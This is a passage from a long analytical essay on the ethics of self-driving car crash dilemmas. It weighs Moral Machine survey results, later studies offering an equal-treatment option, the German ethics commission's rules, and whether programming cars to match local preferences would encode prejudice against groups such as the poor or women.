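Whoever sets the passing distance in this example decides whether 20 cyclists will live and 15 passengers will die, even though no car ever chooses between two certain deaths. A dilemma with one passenger and one cyclist removes the probabilities but keeps the moral question of whether passengers should accept more danger to protect people outside the car.

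Paulo and Kirchmair defend thought experiments on these grounds, as a "laboratory of the mind" in which the moral issue is easier to see. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) is a review of their book by a researcher who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. Hölzer accepts that the cases illustrate real principles but doubts that anyone can program a car from them. Current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and they sometimes miscount the people in front of them. They also have to compare injuries of different severity and outcomes that are only probable.

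According to Hölzer, software can distribute harm unequally even if nobody has written a rule about whom to spare. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A system that reduces the total number of crashes may still move risk from people inside cars to people outside them.

The reply therefore supports using dilemmas to find moral questions, but not to answer them. Knowing that a passing distance trades cyclists' safety against passengers' safety doesn't settle which distance is fair. LaCroix could accept the reply, since he allows that dilemmas have proper uses in machine ethics.

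### The German ethics code

Germany tried to settle some of these questions by principle. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the national automobile club, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. A former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it. Its code has 20 rules, and the seventh and ninth are the most relevant to the Moral Machine.

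Rule 7 applies to hazards that remain unavoidable despite every technical precaution. It gives top priority to protecting human life and requires systems to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people.

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction between people based on personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. The rule forbids those involved in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

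| Preference in the survey | Position under rules 7 and 9 |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Perhaps allowed as a general policy, but no offsetting of victims |
| The young over the old | Prohibited |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Not mentioned |
| Higher over lower social status | Prohibited, if status is a personal feature |
| The fit over the less fit | Prohibited |
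| Women over men | Prohibited |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Required where the pedestrians count as "non-involved" |
| Staying on course over swerving | Not mentioned |

The players and the rules agree most clearly about animals, but not completely. Players spared the criminal less often than the dog, even though Rule 7 requires a car to save the criminal.

The clearest conflict is about age, where players in every country leaned against the commission's position. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on the commission, defended that position in a Technical University of Munich interview, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The headline is slightly misleading, since a programmer who makes a car ignore age also affects who dies. But the victims' families can't say the car was programmed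 to value their relatives less for being old.

Rule 9's treatment of numbers is harder to interpret, because reducing injuries seems to involve offsetting victims. One way to reconcile the two is to consider when the choice is made. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being any of three pedestrians, two on one side of the road and one on the other. A policy of saving the larger group gives that person a two-in-three chance of survival, while the opposite policy gives one in three. Before people know where they will be standing, they all have reason to prefer the first policy. Once the car detects three particular people, the same policy means killing one of them to save the others. Engineers write the policy in advance, but the car applies it to particular people, so both descriptions are accurate, and Rule 9 doesn't specify which should take priority.

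In the case of two elderly pedestrians and one child, the code therefore rules out sparing the child because of age. It may permit sparing the two because there are more of them, but it doesn't require this. Rule 8 adds that decisions in genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend on the actual situation and can't be programmed to be "ethically unquestionable".

In August 2017, the German federal government adopted an action plan to implement the code, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Hölzer describes the resulting 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires accident-avoidance systems to put human life first and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

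UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, goes further. It lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the new path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in any crash. Read literally, these conditions would exclude every fatal swerve in the Moral Machine, whatever the number or age of the people ahead. The car would always stay on course, although the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine in the survey. The regulation was written for real cars, whose brakes usually work, and it covers a more limited kind of automation than robot taxis. But it shows that a rule can settle these cases without ranking people, though it leaves the danger with whoever is in front of the car.

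### A floor of four standards

Language models face a wider range of moral questions than cars do, and in *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose principles for AI in general. They reject aggregated human preferences as a target because coherent, locally accepted preferences can still damage the societies that hold them. Corruption is one of their main examples. Where officials expect bribes and jobs go to relatives, people who refuse to take part lose out, so taking part is rational. An AI that helped each user adapt to these practices would help sustain them.

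In its place they want a "floor" that no local preference can override. It has four parts, each with something outside public opinion to check it against:

- Competence means solving the user's actual problem, and developers can check it against outcomes.
- Factual accuracy is answerable to reality, for example through the success of a model's forecasts.
- Honesty means not asserting what the model's own probabilities indicate is false, which auditors can test by asking the same thing in different ways.
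- Lawfulness means not undermining rules that apply predictably and impersonally to everyone.

The first principle is a goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. For instance, a model may draft a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial, even if that would help sell the product. If no answer satisfies all three limits, the model should decline.

Cultural variation is welcome above the floor. A model should adapt its language, formality and assumptions about which country's law applies. It should also adapt its substantive advice where populations differ over legitimate trade-offs, such as individual ambition against duty to family. A trade-off is legitimate if no external benchmark makes one side clearly correct and neither side requires the model to go below the floor.

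Some of the evidence for rejecting local preferences is weaker than it looks. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections is common, but people can say this about a practice they hate. A more relevant finding is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

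### Whether the floor settles a dilemma

Kazeev and Phan don't discuss the Moral Machine, but their test can be applied to it. No external benchmark establishes whether a car should save one child or two elderly people. A car could follow either policy competently, its manufacturer could describe either honestly, and either could be lawful in a country with no statute on it. By this test the choice is a legitimate trade-off, and under the floor it can vary from place to place.

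Even the principle of saving more lives isn't settled. Competence seems to favor fewer deaths, but Kazeev and Phan measure competence against a chosen goal and treat the choice of a contested goal as a legitimate trade-off. A follower of Taurek who wants to give everyone an equal chance of being saved has a different goal from someone who wants to minimize deaths.

The test works less well for gender. Kazeev and Phan object to an AI that reproduces a population's misogyny, yet they also say that values about gender roles have no external benchmark, and the lack of a benchmark is half of their test for a legitimate trade-off. A car could always spare women, or always spare men, and still be accurate, honest and competent, so the floor doesn't clearly exclude it unless the law prohibits it. Rule 9 of the German code does exclude it, because it contains a principle of equal treatment that the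 floor lacks.

The floor still limits how a machine may handle these choices. A requirement of accuracy would rule out a car acting on a confident guess about someone's age that its sensors can't support. A requirement of honesty would rule out a chatbot presenting its country's majority view as fact. Where a statute settles the matter, as in Germany, a requirement of lawfulness would presumably oblige the manufacturer to obey it. These requirements are useful, but someone who favors matching local preferences could accept all of them.

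### Whose intuitions the principles rest on

Critics of the principles-first view object that principles rest on intuitions too, because philosophers often judge a theory by whether its verdicts about particular cases seem right. LaCroix makes a similar point about the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which philosophers abandoned because of cases Edmund Gettier devised in 1963. In these cases, someone has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know. LaCroix says the success of the cases reveals more about philosophers than about knowledge. If so, replacing the Moral Machine's two million players with a few hundred academics, or with 14 commissioners, may only exchange many people's intuitions for a few people's.

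The worry is more serious because moral theories disagree. Kantians and utilitarians, for instance, disagree about whether age should matter, so the German commission had to take a side. Its members were not elected, and two of them worked for companies that its rules would govern.

Surveys have the problem too, since a few designers decide what to ask and how to combine the replies. A better answer is that people can revise their intuitions, whereas a survey counts each one as a data point. In the method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people compare their judgments about cases with general principles and revise whichever seems less credible. They may have to give up even a strong intuition if it conflicts with everything else they believe.

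Under this method, an objection can matter even if only one person raises it. An 80-year-old who played the Moral Machine could shift the average by less than a millionth. But if she points out that a rule favoring the young would also sacrifice a 41-year-old for a 40-year-old, anyone who holds the rule has to answer her, and they can't do so by citing how many people agree with them. A published principle gives her something to argue against. Fourteen people may write it, but its authority depends on whether their reasons hold up to criticism from everyone else.

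Peterson explains why such criticism can succeed without proving one theory true. Reasonable people can disagree about whether privacy or security should give way when the two conflict, but it is unreasonable to say that privacy is worth nothing. Similarly, people may disagree about whether a child's longer future should count for something in a crash, but nobody can reasonably hold that old people's lives count for nothing.

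Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker when moral theories and public opinion don't give a clear result. On age, for example, the theories conflict, and public support for favoring the young is less clear in surveys that offer equal treatment as an option. They therefore appeal to the right to non-discrimination and conclude that age should be ignored. Human rights are a good tie-breaker because they came out of long political processes in many countries rather than the work of one group of scholars. The screening view, which counts public preferences only after testing them, can use the same tie-breaker.

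Hölzer doubts that human rights add an independent reason, since they may repeat what is already part of one of the moral theories. He also notes that countries that have ratified the same treaties interpret them differently, and that a right may rule out some policies without settling which of the others is best.

The last of these problems limits the principles-first view most. Defenders of this view can give good reasons to exclude status, gender and perhaps age from a car's decisions, and those reasons don't become weaker when a majority disagrees. Even with these exclusions, a car that must hit either two pedestrians or one could save the larger group, stay in its lane or draw lots. Serious moral theories support different choices, and Peterson accepts that a true dilemma always has at least two justifiable answers. If a commission chooses one for the whole country, people can still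 fairly complain that a few people's intuitions have replaced everyone else's.

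## Whether the survey answers show what people want

The complaint that a few people's intuitions have replaced everyone else's depends on the assumption that somebody knows what everyone else wants. So do local matching and the convergence view, which both rely on the Moral Machine's results as a measure of whole countries' preferences. But the game's players were never asked whether a car should take age, gender or status into account at all.

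### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray tested whether people would answer differently if they could refuse to choose between the groups. In April 2019 they recruited about 3,000 people online, in samples designed to match the US and British populations in age, gender and ethnicity. After they removed everyone who failed an attention check, 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons remained.

Each respondent received one of two questionnaires, assigned at random. The first asked them to choose between two policies for self-driving cars, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The second added a third policy, which in this example was to treat the lives of men and women equally. Both had eight questions, each about a single attribute, and neither asked about pets.

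Respondents who had to pick a side leaned the same way as the Moral Machine's players, and 87.7 percent of them chose to save women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 percent chose it. The change was smaller for age, according to the supplementary tables, which *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) discusses in detail. When respondents had to pick a side, 96.1 percent chose to save children rather than elderly people, but 22.2 percent still did when equal treatment was an option, and 77.3 percent chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives, where 60.0 percent chose to save more people and 39.7 percent chose equality.

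The 87.7 percent and the 97.9 percent are compatible because a forced choice measures a conditional preference, in this case which gender the car should save if it has to decide by gender. A survey that asked whether landlords should turn away single parents or pensioners, and allowed no other answer, would show a preference for one group even if almost everybody thought that landlords should turn away neither. Bigman and Gray give the example of a game that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want cars that choose whom to save by race.

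The comparison with landlords is imperfect, because a landlord can accept both tenants but a car with failed brakes can't spare both groups. Someone who chooses "treat them equally" has rejected gender as a reason but hasn't said whom the car should hit.

The experiment also helps to separate two possible problems with the Moral Machine, who played it and which answers it allowed. A more representative sample gave the same pattern of answers under the same restriction, and removing the restriction changed the answers. In these two countries, then, the missing option seems to have mattered more than who took part. Most other research on these dilemmas can't help separate the two problems because it also typically forces a choice between two options, as *How does the method change what we measure?* points out.

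Bigman and Gray say that their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's, but the results match only in direction, not in size. The AMCE for gender in the Moral Machine was 0.12, so players saved the women in about 56 percent of gender dilemmas, far below the 87.7 percent in Bigman and Gray's survey. Someone who slightly favors saving women will choose them every time a survey asks for a general policy, but may often choose otherwise when the pictures also show who is crossing on red and whether the car must swerve. An engineer who wanted to reproduce the spread of opinion would therefore design very different cars depending on which set of answers they used.

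### The missing word "kill"

The Moral Machine team answered the criticism in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), published alongside it. They object that the questionnaire's first two policies mentioned killing and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound more attractive than it was. They suggest that a survey could just as validly have described the third policy as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people."

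Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem. In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third policy was for the car to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for instance, whether the person was a man or a woman. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent), and a smaller majority chose it for age (61.1 percent). On lawfulness, however, 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. Support for saving the larger group rose to 81.6 percent. The original supplementary table swaps the figures for the larger and smaller groups, as Bigman confirmed to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair.

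According to Awad and colleagues, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions between the two studies. They rightly conclude that this kind of survey is sensitive to wording. But support for ignoring gender fell by only about 5 points, compared with 16 for ignoring age. Different respondents may also explain some of the change, since the second study used a convenience sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and included nobody from Britain.

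The harsher wording that Awad and colleagues propose is also flawed. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" could easily suggest a car that kills both groups, but the same number of people would die under any of the three policies. A fair test would describe the deaths equally plainly in every option, and the second study came reasonably close to that.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car used only structural features, such as how many people were at risk and whether it had to swerve. The other also used personal features, including age, gender and status. They chose the first car 89.9 percent of the time.

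This is good evidence that Americans dislike the Moral Machine preferences taken together, but weaker evidence about any one of them. A respondent who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled by sparing executives before homeless people would have had to choose the car that ignored both age and status. The 61.1 percent from the second study is therefore a better guide to opinion about age than the 89.9 percent from the third.

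### What players did with the sliders

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, players who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw a page with nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players moved it towards whichever they thought the car should favor. Anyone who thought age should not matter could leave the slider in the middle or move it there.

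More than 99 percent of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team data from 585,531 users. The results fall into three groups:

- For humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, most positions were clearly to one side, and equality was not the most common answer.
- For women over men, the fit over the less fit, pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving, equality was the most common answer. All four preferences had been weak in the game.
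- For social status, equality was again the most common answer, although players had shown a clear preference for people of higher status when they chose between pictures.

Awad and colleagues see the gap on status as a sign that the players' choices may reflect an implicit bias. They think players would probably be unhappy if a car acted on that bias.

The software set each slider's starting position to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made. A user who had mostly saved the young would find the age slider already near the baby end. To express a belief in equality, this user had to move it, and perhaps admit that the earlier choices had been wrong. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that some people may have left the sliders alone to stay consistent.

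To deal with the starting positions, the team repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. The number of people who moved a slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, depending on the slider, so about two-thirds of users left the least-moved slider where the software had put it. The repeated analysis helps, but someone who drags a slider halfway from the baby to the middle still counts as favoring the young, and might have stopped somewhere else if the slider had started at the other end.

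The sliders' starting positions pulled users towards the answers they had given in the game, so when users still ended up at equality on status, that is strong evidence that they didn't want status to count. The same pull could have inflated support for the young. It is unlikely to explain all of that support, since the people who moved the age slider could put it anywhere, but it could explain why the preference looks so much stronger here than in the questionnaires.

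### Equal treatment and impartiality

Another difficulty is that "treat them equally" can mean several things. Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and can save her only by swerving and killing a man. A car that draws lots gives them equal chances, while one that always stays on course gives the woman no chance. Both cars ignore gender, and it isn't obvious which of them treats the two people equally.

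Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that impartiality describes what people want better than equality does. They take the notion from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. In these dilemmas, those considerations are the possible victims' personal characteristics. Impartiality only rules out deciding by these characteristics, so a car's designers still have to add a decision rule, such as saving the most lives, staying on course, drawing lots or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next.

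Sometimes a single rule isn't enough. In one example, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it swerves left it will kill only the child, and if it swerves right it will kill only the mother. Staying on course is impartial, but it kills both when one could be saved. The rule of saving the most lives rules out staying on course but doesn't settle which way to turn. It works better combined with drawing lots, where the lottery is used only to choose between left and right.

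This ambiguity makes some of the earlier answers hard to interpret. When 39.7 percent of respondents said a car should treat a larger and a smaller group equally, some may have wanted a coin toss, as Taurek would. Others may have meant that every life counts the same, which many philosophers take as a reason to save the larger group. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair doubt that many people would support a coin toss if a survey spelled it out, since about half the time it would kill more people than necessary. In the same survey, only 0.3 percent of respondents wanted cars to save the smaller group.

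To find out which rules people like, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman gave nine scenarios to 102 people in November 2023. The scenarios were three versions each of three dilemmas, which involved a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. The first two answers were always to kill one or the other. The third was an impartial rule, which was inaction in one version, random choice in another and alternation in the last.

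| Scenarios | Share choosing the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| All nine | 68.1% |
| Rule is inaction | 76.1% |
| Rule is random choice | 67.0% |
| Rule is alternation | 61.1% |
| Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Child or elderly person | 41.2% |

When the survey described precisely what the car would do, most people chose impartiality for gender and status. For age, 58.8 percent preferred to save the child. The survey had only 102 participants, so the wider population could be close to evenly split, but support for treating young and old equally is probably well below the 77.3 percent found in Bigman and Gray's first study. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest that the difference may come from asking about a specific rule instead of equality in general. People may like the idea of treating a child and an 80-year-old equally more than the lottery that would carry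 it out.

Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of one social group than by cars that chose at random, even when the group wasn't one they favored. Paulo and his co-authors think that these people liked the impartiality of random choice, not the randomness itself. The greater popularity of inaction in their results fits this reading. But as they acknowledge, letting a car stay on course doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone, and some respondents may have chosen inaction for that reason without caring much about impartiality.

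### Whether players could have ignored age

The popularity of inaction matters for one of the best defenses of the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues point out that every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so players who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves when choosing. If millions of players had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

Keeping the car on course every time was an easy way to show no preference about the victims' age, gender or anything else, because the software decided at random which group was in the car's path. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, which suggests that few people played this way. Yet when the 2025 survey listed inaction as an answer, people chose it about three-quarters of the time.

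The two groups were different people, and 102 is a small sample. But a likely explanation is that players were simply choosing between a child and an old man, and didn't think of the game as a way to vote for a policy. Awad and colleagues concede that players could not explicitly state a preference for equality. They do establish that age mattered to players when they compared possible victims, because otherwise such a large AMCE could not have appeared. But this doesn't show whether players would have wanted age to matter in a rule for every car.

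Awad and colleagues suggest that the game and the questionnaire may be two imperfect measures of the same preferences, or that people may have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified." The second possibility would be a serious problem for local matching, because a machine can't copy a preference that people don't form until a researcher asks about it. This possibility seems more plausible for age, where the answers change a lot with the wording, than for gender or the number of lives.

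### Crashes with uncertain outcomes

The sliders and the questionnaires removed the forced choice, but the deaths in the dilemmas were still certain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants judged cars that faced risk or uncertainty and preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result. This is further evidence that a preference that ranked last in the Moral Machine has wide support as a default rule.

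But Krügel and Uhl (2022) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that braking can't settle the trade-offs of ordinary driving. Their later experiment in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) compared preferences about such risks among almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. The preferences were "strikingly similar" across cultural zones. In every country, the vast majority did not simply want to make accidents as unlikely as possible. That is reasonable, because a higher chance of a scratch can be better than a lower chance of a death.

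If this result holds up, cultural differences may matter much less in ordinary driving than the three moral clusters suggest, and a company might have little to adapt from one country to the next. The clusters could still be real, because people could agree about how much risk each road user should bear but disagree about how to choose between a doctor and a homeless person.

### Who was asked

The Moral Machine's players were internet users who chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Age, income and education had only small effects on the players' answers, which suggests that a different mix of the same kinds of people would have given similar results. But a 70-year-old who plays an online game about car crashes may not be typical of 70-year-olds, and adjusting for age cannot correct for that.

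Bigman and Gray's main study has better samples but covers only two countries, both in the Western cluster. They accept that ethical preferences may vary between cultures, but reply that the game would be poor at detecting a wish for equality in any culture. This is correct, but it shows only that such a wish could exist. There seem to be no comparable studies from the Eastern and Southern clusters that include an explicit option of equal treatment. The slider data could partly fill this gap because players in many countries used the website, but Awad and colleagues reported the data for all users together rather than by country.

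### Which preferences survive

The table compares three ways of asking that let people say an attribute should not count.

| Preference in the game | Chose to ignore the attribute, Bigman and Gray's second study | Chose an impartial rule, 2025 study | Most common answer on the sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Not asked | Not asked | Favor humans |
| More lives over fewer | 17.9% | Not asked | Favor more lives |
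| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Less than 47% | Not asked | Favor the lawful |
| The young over the old | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favor the young |
| Higher over lower social status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equality |
| The fit over the less fit | 88.8% | Not asked | Equality |
| Women over men | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equality |

The preference for saving more lives holds up best. The preference for humans over pets probably holds up too, although it was tested only with sliders whose starting positions were suggestive. Support for sparing lawful pedestrians is real but less secure, since equal treatment was the more common answer in Bigman and Gray's first study. Lawfulness also differs from the victims' other attributes because it concerns what people did. Someone who thinks cars should ignore who people are can still believe that a jaywalker should bear more of the danger that jaywalking creates.

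The surveys do not settle whether most people want cars to ignore age. Hardly anyone wants cars to favor the old, so the direction of the preference is clear. But the share of people who want cars to ignore age ranges from about four in ten to nearly eight in ten, depending on how researchers ask. A government could not honestly claim a public mandate either for a rule that spares the young or for one that forbids it.

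The survey's preferences for sparing women, the fit and people of higher status don't reflect what people want cars to do, at least in the United States and Britain. This is a problem for matching cars to local preferences, because these preferences are among those that most distinguish the Southern cluster from the others. A company that programmed cars for Colombia to spare women and executives would be relying on answers to a question that Colombians had no way to object to.

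## Whether matching would build majority prejudices into AI

Even if researchers run better surveys in Colombia, Japan and elsewhere, with an explicit option to treat people equally, most people in some country may still say that a car should spare an executive before a homeless person. A company could then match that preference knowing that it had measured opinion correctly, but the preference could still be a prejudice.

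### Inequality and women's survival

Awad and colleagues found that players in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare people of higher status. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. Across 98 countries, the correlation was 0.41. They suggested that people who meet inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences. They also suggested that weaker egalitarian norms may lead some societies both to tolerate more inequality and to treat rich and poor less equally in the game.

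The preference for sparing women tends to be stronger where women's health and survival are better, with a correlation of 0.29 across 104 countries. The health and survival index combines women's life expectancy relative to men's with the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which falls where parents kill newborn girls or abort female fetuses. The researchers interpret the correlation to mean that players see men as more expendable where people devalue women's lives less.

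The gender result suggests that a country can be prejudiced even when its AMCE is near zero. A country where parents abort female fetuses might look almost neutral in the game because a custom of protecting women offsets a low opinion of their worth. A car that matched this country's preferences would treat men and women nearly alike, but for a bad reason. Engineers can't tell from the size of a preference alone how much prejudice lies behind it.

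### What an unjust origin would prove

Suppose two countries have the same opinions, but one stops building affordable housing. Twenty years later, that country has many more homeless people, and other residents have grown used to looking down on them. A company that matched opinion in both countries would give homeless pedestrians less protection in the one with the housing shortage. People who had lost their homes through bad policy would then be less safe on the road because of how their neighbors reacted.

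An unjust origin doesn't discredit every belief. People who escaped slavery often hated it because of what they had suffered, and that experience made their judgment better informed. A cause discredits a preference if it would have produced that preference whether or not there was any good reason to hold it. Growing used to seeing people sleep outside seems to be such a cause, since it gives nobody a reason to think an executive's life matters more than theirs.

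The correlations don't prove that the preferences began this way. Awad and colleagues report that their results held when they controlled for several other differences between countries, but both of their explanations for the status result remain possible. Inequality accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in how countries rank on the status preference, and the survival index accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in how they rank on the gender preference. The preferences could also contribute to inequality, if voters who care less about poor people elect governments that do less for them. A pattern among countries also may not hold among individuals. In unequal countries, the players who favored executives may not be the ones who see the most poverty.

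A homeless person loses as much by dying as an executive does, which is a reason to reject the preference for saving higher-status people, whatever caused it.

### Features that the survey left out

The example of a game about black and white pedestrians, which Bigman and Gray extend to religion and disability, suggests an argument against treating the Moral Machine's measured preferences as sufficient:

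1. If the game had varied the pedestrians' race, it might have found a preference for one race.
2. Nobody should build a car that acts on such a preference.
3. The game would have measured it in the same way as the preferences for youth, women and executives.
4. Therefore, the fact that the game found a preference isn't enough reason to build it into a car.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Savulescu and colleagues report that smaller trolley studies have found that some people discriminate by race, social class or disability, and they think the public very probably prefers its own ethnic and religious groups too.

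The argument shows that something other than measurement has to separate prejudices from reasonable judgments, since a method that would pick up the first can also pick up the second. It doesn't show that any of the nine measured preferences is a prejudice. The Moral Machine's designers had already done some of this sorting when they decided which attributes to include. Had they included race, a company that copied every result would have built a car that decided whom to spare partly by race.

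### What a defender of local matching can reply

A defender of local matching could, without contradiction, accept the result and build the car that spares the favored race. Even relativists can avoid this conclusion, because a group's deeper standards may condemn what its members choose. Anyone who accepts it concedes that local matching does not protect people from their neighbors' hostility.

Most defenders of matching would probably prefer to exclude some features, such as race, religion and disability, and match public opinion on the others. They would then need a principle for choosing what to exclude, for example that nobody's safety should depend on the group they were born into, which would also exclude gender. The principle would override public preference wherever the two conflict, so defenders would be conceding the main claim of the principles-first view. They could instead take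 the list from each country's law, which would keep the standard local. But minorities would then have the least protection in countries whose laws already discriminate against them.

Another option is to count only the preferences that people endorse as rules for machines. On the Moral Machine's sliders, the most common answer on status was to treat people equally, so this filter would probably remove the preference for executives. This option stays closest to the original idea, because the standard is still what local people want. But adopting it means accepting that choices in a game aren't enough, and it would still let through any prejudice that people hold openly.

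*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* tests language models in the role of robots that decide whom to help first. In one scenario, a robot must give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient, and whoever misses out risks a setback in mobility. The audit compares how a model's choices vary among four countries with how those countries' Moral Machine scores vary. A model that ignored status everywhere would show no variation, which the audit counts as a failure of pluralism. Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci, who wrote the paper, present the scores as a description of cultures, not a moral standard, and recommend rights-based constraints alongside such audits. Without those constraints, a developer who wanted to do well on the audit would have to train the robot to favor the executive more in some countries than in others.

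### Tests for prejudice

One way to tell a prejudice from a legitimate cultural difference is reflective endorsement, which means checking whether people still want machines to act on a preference after they have thought about it. This test catches biases that people would disown, but it misses sincere bigotry. It can also mislead if respondents claim to favor equality because it sounds better.

Researchers could also tell people what probably caused a preference and see whether they still hold it. It would be fairer to judge the preference by whether they can then give a reason for it that doesn't depend on that cause than to reject it because the cause is disreputable. Hardly any preferences would remain if a disreputable cause were enough to disqualify them. The philosopher Peter Singer suspects that all our intuitive judgments about particular cases come from abandoned religions, warped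 views of sex, or customs that once helped groups survive. Disqualifying preferences for such origins could rule out even the preference for saving more lives.

A third test is whether the people who lose could accept the outcome. In Rawls's version, people choose without knowing who they will be. Savulescu and colleagues argue that such people would want equal chances for men and women, because the expected value of the life ahead is about the same for both.

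Disability shows how this version can go wrong. In the study of scarce resources that Savulescu and colleagues describe, participants always favored non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. But most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if disabled, and surveys suggest that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives. Someone choosing without knowing who they are could therefore reject a life they have misjudged. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that such a person might prefer a coin toss to decide between a blind person and a sighted person, but would not want one to decide between a conscious person and a permanently unconscious person.

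The table applies the three tests to four preferences. The first column relies on surveys that let people choose equal treatment, and these surveys are only a rough substitute for careful reflection.

| Preference | Do people endorse it? | Is there a reason apart from its suspected cause? | Could the people who lose accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher over lower status | Mostly not | Only weak ones | No |
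| Women over men | Mostly not | Only weak ones | Probably not |
| The young over the old | Opinion is divided | Yes, the years of life at stake | Perhaps |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Opinion is divided | Yes, responsibility for the danger | Perhaps, if they could easily have obeyed |

The preference for sparing executives over homeless people is the hardest to justify, because homeless people have no reason to accept being sacrificed for living on the street. Other people's jobs may depend on an executive, but that would be a reason to protect particular people on whom many others depend, including some who are poor, rather than to adopt a general rule against homeless people.

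Gender is slightly more complicated because men who played the game also leaned towards sparing women, so they seem to accept a rule that disadvantages them. But the players could not choose equal treatment, and nearly everyone chose it when Bigman and Gray offered that option. A few reasons for protecting women don't depend on thinking less of men. For example, some women care for small children, but gender would be a very poor way for a car to identify people who do.

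Age differs from gender and status because almost everyone is young first and old later. A rule that protects the young benefits each person early in life and disadvantages them later, so an 80-year-old who had lived under it since childhood would have had a share of its benefits, but someone who was already 80 when it began would not. This argument doesn't show that every country must adopt the rule. People who value a long future and people who stress respect for elders can both give reasons that don't involve contempt for anyone. The weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster therefore looks more like a legitimate difference than a failure to value children.

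People also seem able to defend their attitudes to jaywalkers after learning where those attitudes came from. Suppose a woman learns that she is tolerant of jaywalking because she lives where almost nobody obeys the signals. She can still argue that crossing on red is less reckless where drivers expect it. Someone from a more law-abiding country can argue that a pedestrian who could have waited should bear more of the risk. That argument fails for small children and for anyone whose neighborhood has no safe crossing. A car that couldn't distinguish these people from reckless adults would put some of them at greater risk for something they couldn't avoid.

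These tests leave a company some room to adapt to local views about age and lawfulness. They leave much less for status or gender.

### The tyranny of the majority

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill warned about the tyranny of the majority. He thought people needed protection from oppressive laws as well as from "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling". Savulescu and colleagues apply the warning to machines, since a policy that follows majority preferences can exploit minorities.

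A minority is in greater danger when its members are the people a machine would sacrifice. Suppose that 90 percent of a country belongs to one religion and 10 percent to another, that everyone wants cars to spare members of their own religion, and that cars can tell who is who. A car that follows the majority always sacrifices the minority. Under random dictatorship, the car follows the preference of one person drawn at random before each accident. This gives every voter equal influence, but in an accident between one member of each group, the minority member still dies nine times out of ten.

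Other ways of combining preferences don't necessarily help. Taking the median of people's weights for each attribute separately removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in Feffer and colleagues' model of two unified groups, the majority then wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. They conclude that better voting rules can't reconcile conflicting values by themselves, and that people may also need ways to debate and settle their differences.

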